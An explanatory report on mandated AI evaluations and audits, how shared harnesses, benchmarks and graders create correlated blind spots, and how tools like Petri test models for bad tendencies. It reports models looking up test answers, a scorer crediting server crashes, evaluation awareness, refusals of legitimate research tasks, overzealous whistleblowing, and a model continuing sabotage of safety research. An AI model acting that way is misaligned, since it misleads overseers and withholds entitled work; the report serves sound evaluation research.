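# Limits of Regulator-Mandated AI Evaluation and Documentation Requirements

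## AI evaluations, the tools they use and what regulators ask for

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, so that someone can judge the risk. A developer might test whether a new model can write working attack code, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. Developers first ran such tests voluntarily. Governments then built on the practice, and laws in the European Union and a few American states now require the largest developers to test their models, or at least to disclose how they manage the risks.

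People in the field disagree about what the word "evaluation" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based on interviews with 16 experts, describes a narrow usage, which covers tests of the model and its outputs, and a broad one, which includes the model's effects on users and society once it is in use. The laws on advanced models lean towards the narrow usage. Two common formats within it are benchmarks and red teaming. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions and gets a score that people can compare with other models' scores. In red teaming, people attack the model to find ways to make it misbehave.

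### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to know whether it would make computer crime much easier. (The case and its figures are invented; the steps are the usual ones.)

The evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of how harm could occur. In this one, a criminal group with modest skills wants to extort a ransom from a hospital. It has to find an internet-facing server, get in through a flaw, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and encrypt them. The developer's security staff believe that such groups usually get stuck between getting in and controlling the whole network, so they decide to measure how much the AI model helps at that stage. If the real danger lies elsewhere, such as in emails that trick a nurse into giving up a password, the later steps of the evaluation won't reveal it.

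The staff then build 40 practice networks as test items. Each network has deliberate flaws and a secret string of characters on the machine that is hardest to reach. A model that produces the string has reached that machine.

The harness is the software that feeds the items to the model under test (the target model) and records its answers. In this case it starts a practice network, passes on the task, runs the model's commands, returns the output and keeps a log. It also ends the run after 200 commands, because computing time costs money. The harness matters a good deal to the result, because a model that would have succeeded on the 250th command scores zero, the same as a model that would never have succeeded.

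Elicitation covers the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The public version of a model would probably refuse to help attack a hospital, and repeated refusals would give it a low score that reveals little about what it can do. Developers therefore often give testers a version with weaker safeguards or none for tests of dangerous abilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that American government testers often receive such versions.

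The number of attempts is also part of elicitation, and it can greatly change the same model's score on the same networks. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking any given network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, its expected score is 4 out of 40. With ten attempts per network and credit for any success, its chance on each network is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, and its expected score is about 26 out of 40.

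A grader then scores the answers. Here the grader can be a short program that checks whether each answer matches the secret string. If the items asked for a written plan of attack instead, the grader would have to judge whether the plan would work, so it might be a security expert or another AI model with a marking guide.

The developer sets a threshold score at which it will treat the model as dangerous, say 20 out of 40. The model scores far below the threshold with single attempts but above it with ten. If the score is below the threshold, the developer is supposed to release the model with its ordinary safeguards. If the score reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or hold it back. However, some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that evaluations did not always change what companies did or what they released.

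The instrument is everything in this chain except the decision: the threat model, test items, harness, elicitation, grader and pass mark. The term is useful because "the test" tends to suggest only the 40 networks. Two organisations can write different test items and still share a harness, a grader or a mistaken idea of how criminals work. They also cannot rely on theory to establish that an instrument is sound. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that strong theory supports safety tests in aerospace and medicine, but that no such theory exists yet for general-purpose AI models.

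### How an audit differs

An audit is a check by someone else of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor may run evaluations as part of the job, or may only read documents and question staff. An evaluation yields a finding about a model, whereas an audit yields a finding about a company. (Usage is loose here as well: the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "audit" a contested term in its own right.)

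Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to undergo a yearly independent audit. The auditors confirm that a company has complied with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In the hospital case, if the framework promises a run on 40 practice networks before every release, with one attempt at each, an auditor can establish that the company did this. The audit would not assess whether one attempt is enough, because the company's own framework sets that standard.

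The Illinois audit still gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and must send the report to a state agency and the attorney general, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit clause, but it was dropped from the state's law during months of negotiation that, according to the NYU centre, the industry heavily influenced.

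### Who runs the tests, and what a regulator can order

Evaluators include the developers themselves, many of which have whole teams for the purpose. They also include private external evaluators, which are companies and non-profit groups that test other people's models, often under contract to the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that external evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had trouble getting access.

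The remaining evaluators are government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023, is the model for several of them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. They also describe as a success the adoption of the institute's evaluation tools by non-profit safety groups around the world. This is a success, because good testing software is expensive to write, but it also means that a government institute and a private evaluator may be testing a model with the same software.

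A regulator can place three kinds of mandate on a developer.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, stresses testing before the model first goes on the market and allows either internal or independent external testing. Standardised tools make results comparable, but any fault in them affects everyone who uses them.

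The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access on request. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this access can include source code.

Regulators ask developers to keep records and hand them over. The AI Office can demand technical documentation and reports on a model's risks, and can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers. The American state laws rely mainly on similar disclosure, to the public as well as to officials.

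These mandates affect the hospital test in different ways. A requirement to run tests ensures that some instrument exists. Outside access lets someone other than the developer apply an instrument, whether new or existing. Records let an official inspect the developer's instrument without using the model.

### Where the mandates apply

As of early December 2026, the European Union has the fullest set of rules. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its mildest formal power is to request information. It can also demand access to models, order developers to reduce a risk, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, however, the Commission described technical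 talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers for cases where talks fall short. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Registration has opened, but the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General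 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, and its audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) describes a draft bill in the House of Representatives that would, if enacted, override state AI laws for three years. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of American laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though a federal standard has become more likely.

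Federal testing is voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The centre has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI (the last three letters now stand for "Standards for Super Intelligence"). Its independence is in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

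In addition to these agreements, a presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give government agencies and selected private partners access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge the tools used in this part of federal testing.

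Britain has an experienced AI Security Institute but no mandate for evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on companies' goodwill. On 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the independent verification of safety claims.

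Less than three weeks later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he did so because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and Britain might lose access to their technology if it made rules alone. This argument is about bargaining power and does not address whether compulsory tests would find anything.

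### What a mandate adds

Much of the evidence regulators receive under these laws comes from developers' own tools. What do regulators gain by requiring it?

On one view, legally required testing achieves quite a lot. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in 2024 that testing was voluntary and that companies could choose which evaluations to run. A legal duty at least means that testing happens, and a developer that misleads the AI Office about the results now risks a fine. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that specified the 40 practice networks would be out of date within a year or so. Christoph, however, warns that the European system could produce "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement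 without generating actionable safety information".

The hospital case shows how both could be right. Suppose the developer runs its test with one attempt per network and reports a score of 4 out of 40 to the AI Office, against a pass mark of 20. The office knows that the test took place and can hold the developer to the figure. If the file also gives the number of attempts, an alert official can ask for a run with ten attempts per network. But nothing in the file will point to the nurse's password, because nobody who designed the test thought of it. An outside evaluator might think of it, but one who borrows the developer's networks, harness and settings will probably also get a score of about 4, and the office will have two reports that seem to confirm each other.

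## How shared tests give developers and evaluators the same blind spots

A second report that agrees with the first is useful only if it could have reached a different conclusion.

### How much a second test adds

Suppose that one in ten candidate models has a hidden flaw, and that the developer's test misses 20% of the flawed ones. For simplicity, assume that the test never flags a sound model. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 have the flaw. The test catches 80 of them and passes the other 20 and the 900 sound models. So 20 of the 920 models that pass, or 2.2%, are flawed.

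An outside evaluator now tests the 920 models that passed, 20 of which are flawed. If it repeats the developer's test, and that test missed the flaws because of its design rather than by chance, the same 20 pass again and 2.2% of the passing models are still flawed. If it uses an equally good test whose errors are unrelated to the developer's, only a fifth of the 20 pass, which leaves 4 flawed models among 904, or 0.4%.

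Most pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that a test misses a flawed model, and assume it is the same for both tests. Score each test 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − p², and each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by that variance, which rearranges to:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

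With p = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both tests miss a flawed model is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. Twelve of the 100 flawed models therefore pass both tests, making up 1.3% of the 912 models that pass.

| Second test | Flawed models still passing | Share of passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.2% |
| Identical | 20 | 2.2% |
| Equal quality, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12 | 1.3% |
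| Equal quality, independent errors | 4 | 0.4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second test misses 12 of the 20 flawed models that reach it, or 60%, compared with 20% of flawed models that had not been screened. An evaluator's advertised 80% detection rate may therefore be accurate for flawed models in general but far too high for those that have already passed the developer's screening.

Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, looked at patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first round caught nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, the two rounds together should have caught 99%. But the second round missed the same patient as the first, so the combined rate stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate the size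 of the effect reliably, but its direction matches the formula.

### Why separate teams miss the same things

Tests can have correlated errors even if nobody has copied anything. Suppose that a third of all flaws are hard to find, and that any test misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each test then misses 20% of all flaws. If two teams work separately and their misses among the hard flaws are independent, both tests will miss the same 36% of the hard flaws, which is 12% of all flaws. A correlation of 0.5 produced the same result above.

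*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning, which goes back to the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee, to software that AI models write and check. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model or train on the same public data. Statistical independence is a property of a pair of checks, so someone has to measure it on the pair. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. In the example above, the equivalent ratio is 60% to 20%, or 3, whereas independent checks would give 1.

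In a classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents from several companies and three programming languages. They tested the 48 programs that passed an initial screening, running each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of these joint failures were traced to hard or ambiguous passages in the shared specification.

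In an AI evaluation, the threat model serves the same purpose as that specification. But the experiment also showed that overlapping checks were still much better than a single check. When Ron and his colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

### The same threat model

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark fixes its threat model in advance as a list of harms, and that searching within the list cannot reveal what is missing from it. Gaikwad put 75 requests from HarmBench, an English-language set of harmful requests, to a small open model from Meta, which gave no unsafe answers. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Laboratories that all ran only the English version would probably all have reported no unsafe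 answers.

The study is small. Another AI model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked the labels, so some of the 35 may be mistakes. Stronger evidence supports Gaikwad's comparison with medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Checking a wrong reading with a second oximeter would probably have produced the same error.

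Developers fill some gaps after release, when users' reports of harm inform the next round of tests. Gaikwad accepts that this works to a degree, but points out that incident databases draw mainly on English-language news. The correction is therefore likely to be weakest in the places the original list neglected.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of computer crime. Even two low scores on the hospital networks are therefore weak evidence about phishing emails.

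### The same test items

System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, frequently refer to third-party benchmarks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). One of these is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes it as widely adopted by AI companies. The American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, also used Cybench to score the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and several American models. A company's score and a government's score may therefore come from the same 40 exercises. However, CAISI and its British counterpart used both public and private benchmarks in a joint evaluation of a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.

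If the items don't measure the property that matters, the developer and the evaluator can get matching scores and both be wrong about that property. This is a problem of construct validity (whether a test measures what its makers say it measures), and it is common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all. For slightly under half, the makers reported no evidence or argument that the test was valid.

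Common test sets can also leave out whole topics. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared well-known benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that bear on the gravest risks. The researchers checked public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. All five used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers took MMLU and four other sets from these documents and added the newer Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

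Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies each one tested. The researchers then tried three AI models on the sample, picked the one that agreed most closely with the experts (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and had it label all the questions.

It found no questions on whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. It found 31 on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 56,000 questions covered bias, but 96.4% of them came from a single dataset, BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a largely Western point of view. Both OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ, so if it leaves out a form of bias, such as prejudice that arises only when race and gender combine, neither company's BBQ score will reveal the problem.

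Despite the zeros, developers do test for some of these dangers by other means. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and a biology test set that their own survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic using. They also acknowledge that developers commission confidential tests from specialist evaluators. Google DeepMind has written a test of whether a model can spread copies of itself. An official reading a compliance file can still conclude from the study that high scores on the most commonly cited public test sets are no evidence about loss of control, even if every developer reports them.

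According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments make high-stakes release decisions based partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations, but these evaluations miss risks in new domains and tasks.

### The same software, settings and marking

The harness is probably the most widely shared part of the instrument. In May 2024 UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, lists some of the users. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on it. A staff member at METR, another private evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other government bodies have also adopted it.

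An Inspect evaluation has three main components, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*: datasets of test items, "solvers" that prompt the model and may give it tools, and "scorers" that mark the answers. Evaluators can share these components as well as the harness. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) shows that a London non-profit now maintains the library, which includes Cybench and Google DeepMind's capability tests.

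Two evaluators who use Inspect can choose different items, prompts and limits, but they share its code. If, hypothetically, that code cut off long outputs without warning, models would lose information they needed, every laboratory using it would record scores that were too low, and the scores would agree. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, so such a crude error would probably not last long. A private harness gets less scrutiny and may well contain more bugs, but its bugs would differ from Inspect's.

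Developers pass elicitation techniques to evaluators through conversation as well as code. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions with a developer before and during a test, covering elicitation techniques and the results of internal evaluations, which it uses for calibration. This is sensible, since the developer's staff know the model far better than outsiders who have a few weeks with it. But the evaluator may then miss the same techniques the developer overlooked. Knowing the internal results can also influence which errors an evaluator notices. If the model scored 4 out of 40 in the developer's test, an evaluator who gets 26 will check the set-up for mistakes, but one who gets 5 may not.

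A shared grader can hide a fault in the marking. Hamin and Edelman, of the American testing centre, described a case in December 2025. In a test called CVE-Bench, a model is supposed to break into a server through a known software flaw. Some models crashed the server with a flood of traffic instead, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success. It accounted for at least 4.8% of the logs in the centre's internal version of the test. Staff discovered it by searching old transcripts with an AI tool. If they had simply run the test again, the same scorer would have given the same undeserved credit. (Where the grader is itself an AI model, swapping it for another model may not help either, because different models can make the same mistakes.)

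The threshold is the simplest part of a test to share. UK AISI would like evaluators and companies to agree on a common standard for the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards, which would stop each developer from choosing a convenient threshold. But if the right threshold for the hospital test were 10 out of 40 and everyone had agreed on 20, a model that scored 15 would pass everywhere, even though it needed stronger safeguards.

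### Choosing the snapshot that passes

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, test them, and release one that passes. Even a well-designed test can lose its value when developers use it this way.

The earlier figures can also be applied to a flaw that comes from the training data and is present in every snapshot of an affected training run. The test has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in each snapshot, independently of the others. A developer tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes. If the run is flawed, there is a 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, chance that at least one snapshot passes. Out of 1,000 runs, all 900 sound ones and about 89 of the 100 flawed ones lead to a release, so 9.0% of the released models are flawed, compared with 10% if there were no testing.

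The developer chose the released snapshot because it passed the test, so an outside evaluator who reruns the same test on it will see another pass and learn almost nothing new. A fresh test of equal quality, with independent errors, would bring the share of flawed models down to about 1.9%. The earlier failures are also informative, because the test in this example has no false alarms and a single failed snapshot therefore proves that the whole run is flawed.

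Developers usually respond to a failed test by changing the training, which makes later results harder to interpret. The change may remove the flaw, teach the model to behave well in the tested situations while leaving the flaw in place elsewhere, or make the model better at recognising when it is being tested. The model passes in all three cases, so if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the tests come out well, the final scores do little to show which of these happened.

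The usual precaution is to hold some tests back until the end. UK AISI does something similar when it tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and measures the model on another. But this precaution becomes less effective with use. If the model fails a reserved test and the developer fixes the model with that test in mind, passing it later is weaker evidence about the model.

Leaked test items spoil a test differently, because the answers reach the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates this contamination from "adaptive overfitting", in which repeated testing feeds information into the developer's decisions. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, Inspect Evals' page for Google DeepMind's self-copying test, says the solutions are in an encrypted file to keep them out of training data. Encryption doesn't prevent selection, because a developer needs only the scores for that.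 Secret or randomised items would help against leaks, and also against selection if the developer never sees the results.

A model can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench exercises this way three times and OpenAI's o3 once, in one case by downloading a published walkthrough. Evaluators may also have to trust a developer not to train on the test items. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised o3's results on it. Branford and Kraft report that only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems.

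A leak can make a model look more or less safe than it is, depending on the test. Leaked answers to a hacking exercise make a model look more dangerous, which may delay a release needlessly. Leaked items from a test of honesty or refusal make it look safer, which is the more serious error for a regulator.

### What sharing is good for

Evaluators still have reasons to share some of their work. If two developers report hacking scores from different exercises with different numbers of attempts, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous. CAISI's Cybench scores of 73.5 for GPT-5 and 40.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking can be compared because both models were tested on the same exercises. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that assessors who work with several companies can recognise patterns across them and pass on good practice.

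Shared tools also save evaluators a lot of time. According to UK AISI, evaluators without them have to set up secure practice machines, connect the model and write scripts for each new test, which leaves less time for the test itself. Apollo said that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". An evaluator who saves those months can spend them on a threat model that nobody else has tried. Sharing the harness may therefore make evaluators' errors less alike overall, as long as they use the time to write different tests.

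Shared tests also make results easier to replicate. UK AISI notes that results are hard to reproduce and verify when every team has its own set-up. With common software, an outsider can rerun a developer's test and expect the same result. Investigating a different result can expose misreporting. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone who ran all the benchmarks on one released model could have noticed the discrepancy.

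A rerun can also catch mistakes in running the test, such as testing the wrong snapshot, mistyping a limit or counting a machine crash as a model failure. The 2.2% in the table is based on the assumption that an identical test misses the same models every time. If some misses are random, a rerun will also catch some of the models that the first run missed.

Repeating a test does not reveal errors in its design. To find such an error, a second evaluator has to change the part of the test that contains it, usually without knowing which part that is. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore rerun a sample of the developer's test and spend the rest of the budget on a test built from a different threat model. If the new test indicates a danger that the developer's test did not, the evaluator can use the rerun to check whether a simple mistake in the developer's figures could explain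 the difference.

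## Tests written and run by AI models

An evaluator who wants a test different from the developer's usually has to write one, which takes skilled people a lot of time. AI models can now do much of this work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, an auditor model acts it out in conversation with the target model, and a grader, usually another AI model, scores the transcript. These tools mostly test for bad tendencies, such as lying to users or resisting shutdown, rather than dangerous abilities.

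Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. Anyone can use it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has built it into its testing.

### A Petri run, step by step

Petri is short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. A run starts with a seed instruction, a short description in plain English of what to try. Suppose a researcher writes this one: the target model looks after patient records at a hospital and has deleted some by mistake, and the auditor should find out whether it owns up when a manager asks. (The seed is invented; the steps are those that Anthropic describes.)

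The auditor model makes a plan, names the hospital, and writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that define a model's job). It also defines tools for the target, such as a search of the patient records. Then it writes to the target as the manager. There is no database behind the search tool, so the auditor makes up the results when the target uses it.

If the target refuses to continue, or its output mentions that the situation looks like a test, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try another approach.

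At the end, the grader scores the transcript between 0 and 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Petri runs many seeds at once and picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. AI graders make mistakes, and Anthropic found Petri most valuable when people read transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores.

Petri's makers call each run an audit, although it tests a model and not a company. Runs take little work to set up. The staff in the earlier hacking example had to build 40 practice networks, but for 40 Petri tests they would only need to write 40 short paragraphs.

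### Three versions in seven months

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. The seeds covered behaviours such as deception, power-seeking, cooperation with harmful requests and encouraging a user's delusions. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which is a reason to be careful with this ranking.

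Such speculation is a sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two countermeasures. The first is a realism classifier, an AI model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. The second is a manual revision of the seeds, which added concrete background so that the auditor had less to make up, and moved the opportunities to misbehave to later, less obvious points in the conversation.

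They then counted how often target models said that they might be in a test. On Claude models, the new seeds alone cut this rate by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. A cut of 47.3% would take a model that voiced suspicion in 30% of conversations down to about 16%. The figures cover only voiced suspicion. Anthropic expected silent suspicion to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much. That expectation is open to some doubt because the team had kept revising the tests until models voiced less suspicion, and a method tuned on one measure tends to do best on that measure.

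In the more realistic tests, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the team read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities, which probably explains the drop. A low score can therefore mean that a model passed up an opportunity to act drastically or that it never noticed one.

Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026 with two add-ons, Dish and Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that Dish replaces much of the invented setting by running the target inside the actual coding software of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, with its real system prompt and tools. The auditor still designs the scenario and conducts the conversation, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. Bloom gives more of the work to AI. Users choose a behaviour, and a model writes the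 scenarios for testing it.

### How Britain's AI Security Institute uses it

Anthropic says UK AISI has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute's publications support this and show how much the institute changed Petri. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The threat model is an AI research assistant that works inside an AI company and quietly does bad work on research meant to make later models safer.

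The researchers kept Petri's basic loop but found that its auditor, without enough guidance, could invent "suspiciously convenient and unrealistic tools" and obviously fake tool results. So they inspected the messages sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out its tools and request patterns, and gave the target a matching set. They also wrote their own scenarios, varying the purpose of the research, the method, the target's autonomy and whether the research would change the target itself.

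The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed best in early trials. A Claude model therefore wrote the conversations used to test other Claude models, and in some runs it tested itself.

To check realism, the team showed models pairs of transcripts and asked them to pick out the test. One transcript came from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code, and the other came from the test software running the same kind of task. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, however, every model the team checked could tell the tests from real use.

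The team found no sabotage. The AI grader flagged a few conversations, but people read a sample of them and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. The auditor caused some of these refusals, though anyone who saw only the refusal rate would have blamed the target models. It had been instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound objectionable. In one case, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them instead of giving teaching advice, and the target models sometimes refused the reworded task.

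The institute later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models, two of them before release. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that the institute again found no spontaneous sabotage. The institute also added a test in which the model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

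The institute's testing is partly independent of Anthropic's own. The institute has its own threat model and scenarios, which are the parts most likely to reveal something new. But both use Petri's code, and in at least the first round the institute's auditor was Sonnet 4.5, one of the two auditors Anthropic used for Petri 2.0. Anthropic's realism work also draws on the institute's, and Kai Fronsdal, the first author of the original Petri paper, is a co-author of the full report on the 297 scenarios, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. These exchanges have probably made both sides' tests better, but also more alike.

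### A new owner

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit. Anthropic said Petri should be independent of any AI laboratory so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

Since the transfer, Meridian decides what goes into the code, which seeds come with it and which faults to fix first. If a future version ranks a Claude model above its rivals, critics will find it harder to argue that Anthropic arranged the test to suit itself.

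But changing Petri's owner does not close gaps in its tests. The seeds and scoring scales that Anthropic's researchers devised remain its starting point until someone rewrites them. Claude models may also continue to do much of the testing. An example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the scenarios and act as auditor, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the target. Users can choose other models, though many probably start from the example in the manual. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that an open tool also leaves harder questions unsettled, such as what counts as acceptable behaviour and how to design the tests.

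Meridian also hosts Inspect, the harness that many evaluators already share. This makes it easier for a small evaluator to assemble a complete set of tools, and more evaluators will depend on one non-profit's choices as a result.

### What automated tests add

The most obvious gain from using AI models is the number of tests they can run. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each of the 181 seeds once with each of two auditors, which gave 362 conversations per target. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of conversations, whatever the seed, and the grader always notices it. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>362</sup>, or about 97%. If the fault appears only with one seed, in 1% of its conversations, two runs of that seed give only a 2% chance. Running the seed 300 times would raise the chance to 95%. People would struggle to conduct 300 long conversations from a one-paragraph seed, but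 an auditor model can do it easily.

Speed also lets researchers change one detail at a time. In its first trials of Petri, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for. Its researchers then gave the model less freedom to act, made the company's leaders innocent, or made the wrongdoing trivial, and each change affected how often models reported it. Some models even tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm. A fixed set of questions would have been unlikely to reveal this.

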